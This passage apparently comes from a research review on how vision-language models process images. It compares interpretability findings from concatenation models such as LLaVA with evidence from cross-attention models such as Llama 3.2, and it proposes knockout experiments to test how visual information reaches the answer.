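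The video experiments by Böhle and colleagues show that text positions can carry visual information forward. In one test, the converted Qwen model could attend only to the latest frame, so information about earlier frames had to come through the text, mainly through the marker that follows each frame. The model scored 56.9 on VideoMME, a video-understanding test, compared with 59.0 when it could attend to all the frames. These markers resemble the end-of-image token that Chameleon depends on. Some questions may need only the last frame, though, and a run without the earlier markers would show how much they contribute.

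The table compares this evidence with the main findings from concatenation models.

| Finding from concatenation models | Evidence from cross-attention models |
|---|---|
| The encoder spreads information about an object to nearby patches | Patching in Llama 3.2's encoder also shows information spreading |
| Models fail to use some visual information | Results from Llama 3.2 on scatter plots agree |
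| A few image tokens draw attention in many layers | Llama 3.2 shows a similar pattern, but its cause is unknown |
| Models need few updates to image tokens for general questions | Scores from Böhle and colleagues agree |
| Locating objects depends on attention among image tokens | No test in these studies |
| Naming objects and judging spatial relations use different routes | No test in these studies |
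| The middle layers matter most for reading the image | No knockout test in these studies |
| The logit lens finds object names at image positions | Doesn't apply, because the language model has no image positions |

BLIP also reads images through cross-attention, and Palit and colleagues' causal tracing of it pointed to the later layers. But BLIP is much smaller than Llama 3.2 and isn't built on a large language model, so the result may not carry over.

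Cross-attention models are well suited to testing the two routes. A researcher could switch off the cross-attention output at the last position in one run and at the question tokens in another. Blocking the image in LLaVA increases attention on the remaining text, whereas switching off cross-attention in Llama 3.2 would leave the attention weights among text tokens in that layer unchanged. A drop in accuracy would therefore be easier to attribute to the loss of the image. Causal patching would still be needed to show which route the model normally uses.
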